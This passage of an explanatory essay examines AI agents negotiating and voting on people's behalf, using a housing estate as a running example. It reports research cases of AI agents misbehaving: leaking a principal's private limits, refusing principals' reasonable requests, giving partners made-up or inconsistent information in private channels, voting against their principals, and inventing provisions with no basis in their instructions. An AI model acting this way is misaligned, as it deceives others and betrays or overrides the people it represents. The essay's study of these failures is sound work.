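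Whether agents reduce participation depends on what people would otherwise do. Owners lose civic experience if an agent handles the one meeting a year they used to attend, but not if it handles the twentieth consultation of the year, which they would have ignored. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify people's input, not to replace it, but an agent that makes it easier to stay at home can do both. The estate could limit this by using agents for advice on small questions and holding the street-plan debate in person.

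Lazar and Manuali would still object that experiments make these systems look better than they are. Participants usually discuss matters that don't affect them closely, free of pressure and propaganda, and almost any method of deliberation would look good under those conditions. Most of the evidence in this field, including the DeepMind budgets, comes from experiments like these. Under real conditions, agents might even do worse than people, since a group with much at stake would quickly learn to send wordy and stubborn agents.

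### How the public judges AI in deliberation

Most people invited to take part in a deliberation with AI will have no experience of one. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed a sample of 1,850 people chosen to match Germany's adult population. Each person read about six tasks in running a deliberation, such as choosing participants or summarising the discussion. The researchers randomly assigned three of these tasks to an AI and three to humans, and asked how interested the person would be in taking part and how good the deliberation would be.

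People were less willing to take part when an AI did the work, and they expected the deliberation to be worse. This "AI penalty", as the researchers call it, was statistically clear but fairly small, about 0.15 standard deviations for willingness and 0.22 for expected quality. People were especially reluctant to have AI summarise content, organise arguments or combine opinions, which are the jobs that researchers tend to consider most promising. They were about as happy to have AI check facts as to have humans do it.

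The penalty was small or absent among people who expected AI to benefit society, and larger among those who saw it as a risk. General attitudes to technology made no difference. Similarly, the DeepMind study found that people who already used AI and liked it were more satisfied with all three processes.

The German respondents were judging AI organisers and assistants, not agents that would speak for them. Such an agent might put them off more, or less if they saw it as their own. The DeepMind participants were more favourable, probably in part because they had tried the system and had signed up for online research. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that experience might make people more favourable. But people decide whether to join before they have that experience, so it is their reaction to a description that affects turnout.

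This could bias a decision even if every agent were perfectly accurate. Suppose ten of the estate's owners distrust AI and refuse to send agents, leaving the owners with 25 agents instead of 35, while every tenant and shopkeeper sends one. If the agents award points, plan A now beats plan B by 105 to 90, so the ten owners' distrust of AI changes which street design the estate gets.

Letting those ten owners speak for themselves among the agents would be fairer than leaving them out, but they might find it uncomfortable. One participant in the DeepMind study found it hard to keep up with "the AI bots" in direct discussion, and an owner facing 90 of them would need the organisers to slow the debate to a human pace.

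## How agents form coalitions and strike bargains

Suppose the tenants, owners and shopkeepers on the estate each send one agent, which casts all its group's votes. No group has a majority, so an agent needs partners to pass its group's plan. A winning coalition is a set of groups with enough votes to impose a proposal. Under a simple majority, any two of the three groups are enough.

### Why no deal is safe

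The core is the set of outcomes that no winning coalition would prefer to replace. On the estate it is empty because of the majority cycle. Whichever plan two agents agree on, the third can offer one of them a plan it prefers. The owners' and shopkeepers' agents can replace plan A with C, the tenants' and owners' agents can replace C with B, and the tenants' and shopkeepers' agents can replace B with A.

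Game theorists describe the choice of partners as a hedonic game, in which each agent cares only about who else is in its own coalition. Suppose each pair of agents would settle on a different plan, and that because of these plans the tenants' agent would rather work with the shopkeepers' agent, the shopkeepers' agent with the owners' agent, and the owners' agent with the tenants' agent. A grouping is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move to another coalition or stand alone. None of the three possible pairs is Nash-stable, because one partner always prefers the agent outside. A deal among all three could also break down, since two of them could do better by leaving together.

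Bargaining between agents would still end, because somebody has to make the last offer. The order of offers can matter more than what anyone wants. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) gives the example of Alice, Bob and Carol, who take turns, in that order, to propose how to divide a sum of money. A proposal needs two votes to pass. If they reached the third round, Carol would offer Bob the smallest amount he would accept and leave Alice with nothing. Alice would therefore lose nothing by accepting zero in the second round, so Bob could keep the whole sum. That would leave Carol with nothing, so she would accept zero in the first round, and Alice could take everything.

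When people played games like this in a laboratory, the results became more equal as the games became more complex. An agent that can calculate three rounds ahead might be less generous than those players were.

### Building a majority one compromise at a time

Groups that can invent new proposals have more ways to agree than groups that choose from a fixed list. *United for Change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2020) models how such groups could find a widely supported change to the status quo, which is the outcome if nobody agrees. Every agent has an ideal point in a space of possible proposals, and it supports any proposal that is closer to its ideal than the status quo is. The process succeeds if it ends with a coalition of everyone who supports the most popular proposal.

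Whether coalition building succeeds depends on what moves the agents can make. Suppose proposals differ only in one number, and the status quo is 0. Three agents want 1, four want 5 and three want −1. Seven of the ten would support 1. But if agents can only switch one at a time, and only to a coalition at least as large as their own, the agents at 5 can't leave their group of four for the group of three at 1. The agents at 1 won't move to 5 because they prefer 0 to 5. If the four agents at 5 can join those at 1 as a bloc, the seven form a majority. Elkind and colleagues prove that bloc moves always succeed when all proposals lie on one line.

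With two or more dimensions, the agents also need to write new proposals and go ahead without members who disagree. Two coalitions might find a compromise that most of their members like, while the rest stay in their old coalitions. If the agents can write any compromise they want, deals between two coalitions at a time are enough.

Deals between two coalitions are not always enough when the agents face several yes-or-no questions. Suppose five households are considering crossings, trees and a loading bay for their street. One household wants only crossings. Two form a coalition for trees, and one of them also wants crossings. The other two form a coalition for a loading bay, and one of them also wants crossings. Three of the five would support adding crossings alone, but any two coalitions include only two of those supporters, so a deal between them would create a group no larger than the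 existing pairs. All three coalitions have to meet at once. With four yes-or-no questions, as many as five coalitions may have to meet at once. An estate whose agents bargain only in pairs could therefore miss a proposal that most households would support.

Elkind and colleagues didn't specify where compromises come from. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025), an AI mediator proposes them. Each agent starts as a coalition of one. The mediator picks two coalitions and proposes a compromise, and their members vote on it. In the simplest version, agents vote for anything they prefer to the status quo, and those in favour form a new coalition around the compromise. The mediator repeats this until one coalition contains a majority of the agents.

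Suppose the estate spends nothing on street trees. The tenants have already formed a coalition that wants to spend 4,000 euros, and the owners have formed one that wants to spend 10,000. In thousands, the average weighted by the size of each coalition is

(40 × 4 + 35 × 10) / 75 = 6.8

The tenants accept 6.8 because it is 2.8 away from their ideal, while the status quo is 4 away. The owners also accept it because it is 3.2 away from theirs, while the status quo is 10 away. The new coalition has 75 households, so the process stops before anyone asks the shopkeepers what they want.

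If the tenants wanted to spend only 3, the average would be 6.27. That is further from their ideal than the status quo is, so they would refuse it. But they would accept anything below 6, and the owners would accept 5.9, so a mediator that proposes the average can miss a deal that both sides would take.

The averages above follow Briman and colleagues' description of their method, but their formula gives a different result. It tells the mediator to choose the point x that minimises

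w₁d(p₁, x) + w₂d(p₂, x)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two coalitions' current proposals, w₁ and w₂ are their shares of the combined membership, and d is distance. Briman and colleagues state that in ordinary space this gives the weighted average. But the weighted average minimises the sum of squared distances, while the sum of plain distances on a line is smallest at the larger coalition's own position. The larger coalition therefore has to compromise if the distances are squared, but not if they are plain. With the tenants at 4, the formula, which uses plain distances, would propose 4, and the owners would accept because even that is better than nothing.

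The method also gives agents a reason to lie. If the owners claimed to want 12, the average would rise to 7.73, which is closer to the 10 they really want, and the tenants would still accept. If they claimed 15, the tenants would refuse and the deal would fail. Both papers assume agents are truthful.

Briman and colleagues tested their mediator in simulations with 10 to 1,000 agents. GPT-3.5 wrote each agent an ideal sentence of up to 15 words on how to deal with global warming, and the mediator drafted sentences that combined two coalitions' positions. The agents' preferences depended on the numerical distance between sentences. With the best prompt, a mediator that wrote ten drafts and chose the one closest to the weighted average needed an average of 4.8 rounds to form a majority. A mediator that wrote only one draft needed 7.5 rounds, and one that proposed random sentences needed 41.8.

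Even random sentences sometimes worked, which suggests that the standard was low. Most agents preferred many sentences to the status quo, but those sentences weren't necessarily good compromises.

The researchers also tried a rule of coalition discipline, under which agents could leave a coalition only if enough of its members approved. When agents refused everything that was worse for them than the status quo, some of these runs passed 10,000 rounds without producing a majority. But when disciplined coalitions did agree, the result was closer to what their members wanted. A group that gives its negotiating agent strict instructions faces much the same trade-off, because it may get a better deal but runs a higher risk of getting no deal.

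### Whether agents stick to their coalitions

An agreement is of little use if one of the agents soon abandons it. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measured how often language-model agents settle into Nash-stable groups. Six agents, two each running on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, divided themselves into teams to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, one agent could move to a team it preferred. A run counted as stable if the agents reached a grouping that none of them wanted to leave.

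Guo and colleagues ran 400 trials with each of three types of prompt. With ordinary instructions, 41.8% of runs were stable, compared with 58.4% when agents were prompted to reason step by step and 73.2% when they worked through a list of questions about each team's skills, gaps, likely performance and coordination costs. The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to consistency, because agents using the list gave the same answer to a repeated question 86% of the time, compared with 64% under ordinary instructions.

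Small inconsistencies add up. If a run depends on five close decisions and ten easy ones, and agents are consistent on 86% of the close ones and 98% of the easy ones, the chance that they are consistent on all fifteen is about 38%.

But a stable team isn't necessarily a good one. Guo and colleagues value a team by averaging its best scores in the three skills and subtracting a penalty for coordination that rises with the team's size. The members share the result equally. By this formula, one GPT-4 agent was worth 0.57 on its own. In a run that the study presents as a success, that agent joined two others, which cut its share to about 0.04. All six agents would have done best alone. The formula may be a poor guide to how useful the teams were, but the 73.2% clearly measures whether agents stood by their choices, not whether the choices made sense, so a tenants' agent could meet that standard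 by staying in a coalition that does nothing for the tenants.

Mixing models seems to make coalitions less stable. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, 81.2% of runs were stable when all the agents ran on Claude, compared with 73.2% for the mixed group. In *NomicLaw* (2025), where agents proposed rules and voted on them, agents in mixed groups changed their votes from one round to the next 72% of the time, compared with 43% when they all used one model. Some of those changes may have been sensible responses to new proposals. An estate whose three groups each choose their own supplier should still expect promises between agents to be fragile, unless something outside the agents enforces them.

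### The Flemish coalition of 2019, replayed

In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) used political parties' written records of what they wanted and what they got to simulate the coalition talks after the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. They trained a separate agent on the manifesto of each party in the coalition that formed: the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld. The training was necessary because ordinary chatbots are too agreeable to keep defending a party's positions for long.

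The agents negotiated over 22 policy areas, stating their red lines and looking for common ground. A formateur, the Belgian term for the person who leads coalition talks, drafted an agreement and revised it over four rounds. This job went to the largest party, N-VA, as is the custom in Belgium, so the formateur ran on N-VA's model with instructions to act as a neutral broker.

Another model then traced each provision of the final agreement back to the manifestos. A party scored three points for a proposal adopted intact, two for one adopted in a weaker form, and one for contributing to a provision that combined several parties' ideas. The table shows the average scores over three runs.

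| Party | Share of the coalition's seats | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| CD&V | 27.1% | 31.8% |
| Open Vld | 22.9% | 28.2% |

The smaller parties had influence out of proportion to their seats, which isn't necessarily a mistake. The coalition held 70 of the 124 seats in parliament, and no two of its three parties together had a majority, so any of them could have brought it down by leaving. The scoring also helps small parties, because it gives a point to every party named in a joint provision and counts a measure on animal welfare as much as one on the budget.

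The choice of formateur also affected the balance. Van Mulders and colleagues gave the formateur each party's Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power, to encourage realistic bargaining. In early tests, a formateur without party training favoured moderate parties even with those figures. A model chosen as a neutral chair may therefore still favour some parties, so a group should test it on invented parties before using it.

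Most worryingly, 28.9% of the provisions had no source in any manifesto. Some were already in the agents' opening statements, but most appeared during the talks. One set a target of 1.15% of national income for education, a figure that came from no party. This is a nuisance in a simulation, but if the agents had been real representatives, more than a quarter of the provisions would have had no basis in anyone's instructions.

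An estate could require every clause to cite the instructions it is based on, and delete any clause that has no such basis. This would still allow creative compromise. Provisions that combined several parties' proposals matched the real 2019 coalition agreement slightly better than those taken directly from one manifesto, and both matched it much better than invented provisions did.

Of the provisions, 45.8% appeared at least in part in the real agreement, but only 9.9% appeared in full. This is limited evidence that agents can predict a coalition's programme, because a language model judged the matches and the agents' underlying model may have been trained on text about the real agreement. The researchers also chose the three parties in advance, so the agents negotiated a programme but did not choose their coalition partners.

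### Buying and trading votes

*Training AI to Govern for Us* describes how the Stanford students put their trained agents into a mock legislature. Each agent had 100 tokens and voted on the three shareholder proposals that had most divided the class. Agents could make speeches and pay each other to change their votes. Software enforced every deal they accepted, and the students could watch but not step in.

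The agents often paid for votes they already had. In a chamber of 30, 16 votes are enough to win. An agent with 13 allies has 14 votes including its own, so it should try to win over the two cheapest opponents. Paying its allies achieves nothing unless somebody else is trying to buy them. One agent voted against all of its student's preferences without explaining why. Another switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most, and the student suspected that training had taught the agent which positions to take but not how firmly to hold them.

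One agent did better by selling its vote on the proposal its student cared least about and spending the tokens on the other two. The teachers don't know whether this was strategy or luck. The episode shows what goes wrong when agents know how their principals would vote on each question but not which questions those principals care about most. It doesn't show how badly a strong agent would bargain with something real at stake, because all the agents ran on a small model and the tokens were worth nothing outside the game.

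Trading votes across questions, known as log-rolling, can help or harm the group as a whole. Suppose the shopkeepers want a loading bay and the owners want a private car park. Each project gives 5 points to every household in the group that wants it and takes 3 points from every other household. If the estate votes on them separately, both fail. If the owners' and shopkeepers' agents agree to support each other's project, both pass with 60 votes.

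| Group | Households | Loading bay | Car park | Total per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 40 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Owners | 35 | −3 | +5 | +2 |
| Shopkeepers | 25 | +5 | −3 | +2 |

The trade leaves the estate 120 points worse off in total, because the tenants lose more than the other two groups gain. But if other households lost only 1 point from each project, the same trade would leave the estate 160 points better off. Vote trading lets a small group that cares a lot prevail over a larger one that cares little, which separate majority votes don't allow. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how much people outside the deal lose.

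Bargaining over votes differs from ordinary trade because the result can bind people who weren't part of the bargain. The Stanford article mentions Anthropic's Project Deal, in which agents for 69 employees struck 186 deals over real goods. An employee whose agent overpaid lost money, but the deal didn't bind anyone else.

### Who makes the offer, and who gets one

Influence also depends on who controls the final proposal. In one game from *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, three agents needed a unanimous vote to change anything, and one of them chose the only plan that went to a vote. The groups stood to receive these payoffs:

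| Plan | Proposer's group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| The second agent's request | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| The proposer's offer | 77 | 33 | 71 |

The second agent voted against the offer, so all three groups got the payoff for no agreement. Anyone who saw only the votes would blame the second agent for the failure, although it had asked for a plan that would have made everybody better off. In all 60 games in the experiment, the agent at risk of a loss made such a request. A record of a negotiation should therefore include the proposals that never reached a vote.

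Agents that can identify untrustworthy partners don't necessarily reach more agreements. In one set of results from *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents using several methods of judging trust correctly identified between 93% and 97% of untrustworthy partners. They reached agreement in 94% to 97% of cases, compared with 94.5% for agents without such a method, though that high baseline left little room for improvement.

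When people and agents bargain together, people may offer the agents less. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 Americans play a three-player game in which any two players could agree how to divide 12 points. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but people made all the decisions. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. Others left them out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms when they were included. They did worse even in deals that all three players accepted.

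Describing the AI in the instructions as independent or as acting for a human made no clear difference. A shopkeeper who sends an agent to a meeting where some owners speak for themselves could therefore lose out just because the agent is labelled an AI. The estate could hide who is a person and who is an agent, but many people would object to bargaining with a machine without knowing it. The estate could instead have either everyone or nobody in a given negotiation send an agent.

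### Trading away what a member needs most

An agent for a group can make a deal that is good for the group on average but terrible for a few members. For example, the tenants' agent might win plan A by giving up the level crossings that six households need. Those households might fairly object that the agent traded away something of theirs to get everyone else a quiet street.

One remedy is for each household to rank its priorities and tell the agent what it would give up to protect the top ones. The agent then has to consult any household whose top priority is at risk. But this protection gives households a reason to exaggerate their top priorities. The estate could give each household 100 points to divide among its concerns, so that claiming more for one means claiming less for the others. That is fairer, but a household that has to put all its points into wheelchair access has none left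 for the other issues its neighbours can try to influence. People also have to make hard choices before they know what the options are, and many won't have thought about them.

Red lines are stricter because the agent may not cross them, whatever it is offered. They work only if the agent keeps to them under pressure and doesn't reveal the private information behind them. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models on situations in which an agent deals with someone whose interests conflict with its principal's. In their example, a car seller asks for 15,000 dollars, would accept as little as 12,000 and tells the agent to keep that secret. A buyer asks for the lowest price, and a bad agent reveals it. When the buyer then offers 11,500 and threatens to leave, the agent gives in and adds that the seller is keen to sell.

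Nine of the models failed in under 20% of the cases. Three others failed in more than half, mostly because they refused their own principals' reasonable requests. Li and Shi tried to make agents more loyal with a set of written rules and with extra training, but with both methods, fewer leaks meant more refusals. A shopkeepers' agent that won't tell the shopkeepers what it has offered is hardly better than one that tells the owners too much, though newer models may manage this trade-off better.

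Red lines also make agreement less likely, and the effect grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose each of the 100 households has an independent 1% chance of having a red line that rules out a given draft. The chance that nobody rules it out is about 37%. If each household's chance is 5%, that falls to less than 1%. To build anything, the estate has to limit red lines to serious matters, such as access to one's home or the survival of a business, and somebody has to judge which ones qualify.

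An agent can also put loyalty to its coalition ahead of a member's needs. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulated parliaments in which some legislators represented both a district and a party. When the two conflicted, legislators running on Qwen3-14B voted for their district's interests only 6% of the time, while those running on Gemma 4 did so 54% of the time. The simulation's payoffs gave the district more than twice the weight of the party. If the tenants' agent has promised to vote with the owners on everything, the choice of model may determine whether it breaks that promise when the tenants need it to. It would be safer for the agent to promise its vote only on specific, named questions.

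### Deals made out of sight

Agents can hold many private conversations at once, and they aren't always honest in them. The coding agents in *SCARCE* (2026), which had to negotiate over slots in a shared order of work, used private channels to trade concessions. Some talked to two others separately and gave them inconsistent information, by making things up or leaving things out, which kept the others from coordinating. On the estate, the shopkeepers' agent could promise the owners it would support plan C and the tenants it would support plan A, then wait to see who offered more.

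A secret deal also prevents a group from judging its own agent. Suppose the tenants' agent wins plan A by promising its vote on next year's parking charges. The tenants would see that they had won plan A but not what their agent had promised in return, so they couldn't hold it to account for the promise. The promise would also exceed the agent's mandate if they had authorised it to negotiate only about the street.

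The obvious remedy is to publish deals, and the timing matters. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, report from interviews with frontline negotiators and studies of climate conferences that real agreements usually grow out of a series of binding deals between two parties or a small group. Each deal limits what the others can still agree to. They built games that work this way, some from position papers written for a climate negotiation exercise, and tested several strategies, none of which used a language model. No strategy was best in every game. A strategy that takes whatever helps now does well when progress comes in small steps, but it can fail when a goal brings no benefit until every part of it is in place.

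Early side deals may settle most of an agreement before it reaches a vote as a whole. Agents should publish each deal when they make it, while the groups left out of it can still respond.

Openness also has drawbacks. Negotiators often float a concession to see what it might bring, and a shopkeeper who reads that the agent "offered" the loading bay may demand the agent's dismissal before learning what the owners would have given in return. Published conversations would also reveal every group's limits to the others. The estate could keep the conversations private and publish only the terms, with a rule that no unpublished promise counts. Software can enforce that rule for votes, as the Stanford system enforced its deals. It can't stop two agents from honouring an understanding they never wrote down, so someone independent should be able to inspect the private messages afterwards. Members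 would still need a chance to vote on the published terms.

### Minorities that always lose

One advantage of an empty core is that it gives losers a reason to accept defeat. Because no coalition is safe, a group that loses today can break up the winners tomorrow by offering one of them a better deal. That chance disappears if the same groups always stick together. If the tenants and owners, who all live on the estate, came to agree on everything that affects the shops, the shopkeepers would lose every vote by 75 to 25, however well their agent bargained.

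Majority rule gives agents little reason to prevent this. In the experiment on vetoes, each of the 15 changes that passed under majority rule when the groups' interests conflicted left one group with fewer points. Requiring unanimity raised the worst-off group's payoff by about 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over all games, including those in which the groups' interests agreed.

But a veto also changes which plans can survive, as the estate's three plans show:

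| Rule | Who can impose a plan | Plans in the core |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Any two groups | None |
| Two-thirds majority | Tenants and owners, with or without shopkeepers | A and B |
| Simple majority, with a veto for shopkeepers | Shopkeepers with at least one other group | C |
| Unanimity | All three groups together | A, B and C |

A two-thirds rule makes the estate's decisions more stable, but the shopkeepers' favourite plan, C, is the only one that can still be replaced. The tenants and owners have enough votes to replace it with B without the shopkeepers. Giving the shopkeepers a veto to protect their 25 households makes C the only secure plan, although the other 75 households prefer B. The shopkeepers can join the owners to replace A with C, or the tenants to replace B with A, but nobody can replace C without them. Unanimity treats the groups alike, but it protects any plan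 the estate has already adopted, however many people have come to dislike it. If the estate hasn't adopted a plan, any group can keep the street as it is.

A narrower veto would do less damage. The shopkeepers could veto changes to deliveries and shop access, but not to trees or play areas. The estate could also guarantee each group the right to put one proposal to a vote. That right would have put a plan that benefited everyone on the ballot in all 60 games described above, although nobody ran the games that way. It has little downside, but it wouldn't protect the shopkeepers on its own, because a permanent majority could still vote down their proposal.

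The hardest question is who counts as a group. The six tenants who need level crossings are also a permanent minority, and they are in a weaker position than the shopkeepers because they have no agent of their own. If every such minority had a veto over everything, the estate would again need unanimous agreement, but if the majority decides which minorities deserve a veto, it can leave out those most likely to use it. The best time to settle this is before anyone has drawn a plan, when the owners can't yet be sure that they won't need a veto themselves.

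## Unequal agents, shared models and manipulation

Equal votes don't guarantee equal power. On the estate, the vote count would look normal even if one household's agent bargained better than its neighbour's, another household lied about its ranking, a developer invented households, or one company's model ran all 100 agents.

### Better agents get better deals

In December 2025, Claude agents spent a week buying and selling the belongings of employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each of 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what price. Each agent had 100 dollars to spend and made deals without checking with the employee it represented. The agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

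Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, without telling employees how the versions differed. In two of the four, including the one that counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Employees with Opus made about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market with a median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

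The employees with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. The sample is too small to show that nobody could tell. But a shopkeeper on the estate would probably find it harder to tell than these employees did, because they could compare their results from all four markets and the shopkeeper would see only one deal.

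Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales, so a better prompt may not make up for a household's weak agent. In the DeepMind budget discussions, however, wordier and more stubborn agents gained influence.

Older models show a similar gap. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents haggle over electronics, cars and houses. Sellers with a weak agent earned 7% to 14% less than in negotiations between two strong agents, and buyers with a weak agent paid 1% to 2% more. Some buyers' agents revealed the buyer's budget, and the seller's agent then raised the price to match it.

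However, a stronger model doesn't always get the larger share. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer with private information about demand for a product bargained with a seller over quantity and payment. Stronger models were better at finding deals worth making. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

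The split of the gains depended more on which company had made the model. When both sides used the same model, buyers averaged 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model kept 27% when it sold to other companies' strongest models. Matching agents by their scores on general tests would therefore not make the estate's bargaining equal.

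Liang and Xu told each agent in its prompt how costly delay was, and these settings explained 90% of the variation that the design produced in how the gains were divided. This needn't contradict Project Deal, where employees could only ask for a tougher style. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, by contrast, both sides knew exactly how patient the other was supposed to be.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents understood their partner's preferences early on but didn't reliably use them to get better terms. Opening offers largely determined the final agreements. The estate could reduce the advantage of making the first offer by starting every negotiation from a neutral draft. It could also pay for every household to use the same model, though they would then all depend on one supplier.

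### Rankings worth faking

Even equally capable agents can gain by misreporting what their households want. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that a better voting rule can't fully prevent this. Their theorem covers any rule that picks one winner for every possible set of rankings, without using chance, when at least three options can win. Under such a rule, either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins, or a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

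The Borda count isn't a dictatorship, so somebody must sometimes have a reason to lie about their preferences. On the estate, the shopkeepers have a reason to lie. They rank the plans C, A, B, and if everyone is honest, their last choice, B, wins.

| Rankings submitted | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 105 | 110 | 85 | B |
| Six shopkeepers submit A, C, B | 111 | 110 | 79 | A |
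| 33 owners also submit C, B, A | 111 | 77 | 112 | C |

If six shopkeepers put A above C, A wins, which is their second choice rather than their last. If five of them have already done so, A and B are tied at 110, and the sixth can decide the result alone. But the owners rank A last. If 33 of them respond by putting C first, the estate builds plan C, which is the owners' second choice but came last when everyone was honest.

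Lying can also backfire. In the earlier example, six tenants can make A win by moving B to last place, but if more than 20 do it, the winner is C, their true last choice. People seldom know enough about their neighbours' votes to avoid this. Agents that have just debated overnight may know every ranking and can test thousands of false ones in seconds, and a single agent that submits all 40 tenants' rankings can easily coordinate them.

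An agent might also lie without being told to, if its household asked it only to get plan A. The estate could require each household to approve the ranking its agent submits and any later change. That would catch agents acting on their own, but not a household that wants to lie.

For some questions, a rule can remove the incentive. Suppose the households have single-peaked preferences about how much to spend on trees, so each has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. If the estate lists everyone's favourite amount in order and picks the middle one, exaggerating doesn't help. A household that wants more than the middle amount can't raise it by asking for even more. The theorem concerns rules that must handle every possible ranking, so it doesn't rule out this method.

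### How much people tell their agents

People can also influence a decision by choosing how much to tell their agents. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model this as a game between two people, Alice and Bob. Each wants the group to choose a particular point on a scale, such as an amount to spend. Each decides how much to reveal to an agent, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. On average, the agent then reports that its principal wants

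λ(α)θ + [1 − λ(α)]μ

Here θ is what the person really wants, α is how much they reveal, and μ is what the model assumes people want before it has heard anything. The weight λ(α) rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. The group's decision is the average of the two reports, and each person tries to minimise

(θ − decision)² + c(α)

The first part measures how far the decision is from what they want. The second is the cost of communicating, which grows without limit as α approaches 1. In equilibrium, neither person can do better by changing only how much they reveal.

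Nobody reveals everything in equilibrium. People reveal more when they are on opposite sides of the model's assumption, because each wants to stop the other from pulling the decision away. They reveal less when they are on the same side, because each benefits from what the other reveals without making the effort.

Suppose the model assumes households want to spend 4,000 euros on trees, and two households both want to spend 6,000. With the functions from Chen and colleagues' simulations, and amounts in thousands of euros, each household sets α at one half and the agents choose 5,000. If one household wanted 6,000 and the other 2,000, each would set α at three quarters and the agents would choose 4,000. The households would have reached the same compromise in person, but the agents would also have chosen 4,000 if neither household had told them anything.

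Measured only by how far the decision is from what the two people want, agents can never do better for the pair than direct participation, which the model assumes reveals their wishes perfectly. They can still leave the pair better off if taking part in person is costly enough. If g is the distance between the agents' decision and the one the two would have reached in person, agents help when the cost to each person of taking part exceeds

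g² + average cost of communicating with the agents

That comes to about 1.69 in the model's units in the example where both households want 6,000, and about 1.39 in the example where they disagree.

Agents can help one person but leave the pair worse off overall. If Bob's wishes are close to the model's assumption and Alice's are far from it, Alice's imperfect agent may move the decision towards what Bob wants. The model's assumption then works like an extra vote for Bob. The game has only two players and no outright lies, so it can't predict how 100 households would behave. But any system whose agents fill gaps with a default could similarly favour people whose wishes are already close to that default.

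### Invented households

Copying an agent takes almost no effort, so a dishonest property developer may be able to change the result by inventing households instead of persuading real ones. Suppose the developer registers three fake households, each with the ranking A, C, B. Under the Borda count, plan A now wins with 111 points to B's 110. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one person controls many apparently separate identities.

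The developer could give each false agent its own biography and writing style, so looking for similar opinions wouldn't reliably expose them. It might also flag honest users, since agents for real users on Habermolt wrote very similar opinions too. Checking identities only when the votes come in would be too late, because agents tend to adopt answers that many of their peers hold. A crowd of false agents could therefore sway the debate even if the estate later threw out their votes.

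The usual remedy is proof of personhood, which shows that every account belongs to a different real person. Organisers can check official documents, take biometric scans, or have people vouch for each other in person. The case for it is strong wherever votes count equally, because without it anyone can gain influence by paying for more agents.

Identity checks also pose a serious privacy risk. An agent may hold hours of its owner's political opinions, and an identity check can link these to a name. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises to stop them registering twice. People can't change their irises if the data leaks, as they could a password. Spain's data protection agency ordered World to stop collecting such data there in March 2024. Checks based on documents exclude people who have none, including many refugees.

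Organisers can better protect privacy by checking each person once and then issuing an anonymous token that cryptography prevents anyone from linking to that person. The estate could use a simpler method and post a single-use code to each of the 100 addresses, which would keep out the three participants the developer invented. But anonymity is harder to protect in such a small group, because an agent that mentions a delivery trolley and a loading bay has probably revealed which shop it represents.

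Proof of personhood doesn't show who controls an agent. A landlord could offer ten tenants a month's free rent to let the landlord write their agents' instructions. The landlord would then control ten votes, even though all ten tenants are real people. A secret ballot discourages this kind of bribery because the briber can't check how people voted. An agent's log of its instructions and votes removes that protection, because a tenant can show it to the landlord. The estate could let every household secretly replace its agent's vote before the count, so that the log wouldn't prove how the household finally voted. Estonia uses a similar safeguard in its online elections, where people can vote again and only the last vote counts.

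### A hundred agents with one model

Even if every agent belongs to a different person, many may run on the same model and make the same mistakes. This undermines one of the main arguments for majority decisions, the Condorcet jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) states the classical theorem for an odd number of voters choosing between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that voters judge independently and that each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. The majority's chance of being right then rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

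For 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least 51 are right is

Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101

C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 101. The sum is about 98%. If the voters are 101 copies of one voter, they are all right or all wrong together, and the majority is right only 60% of the time.

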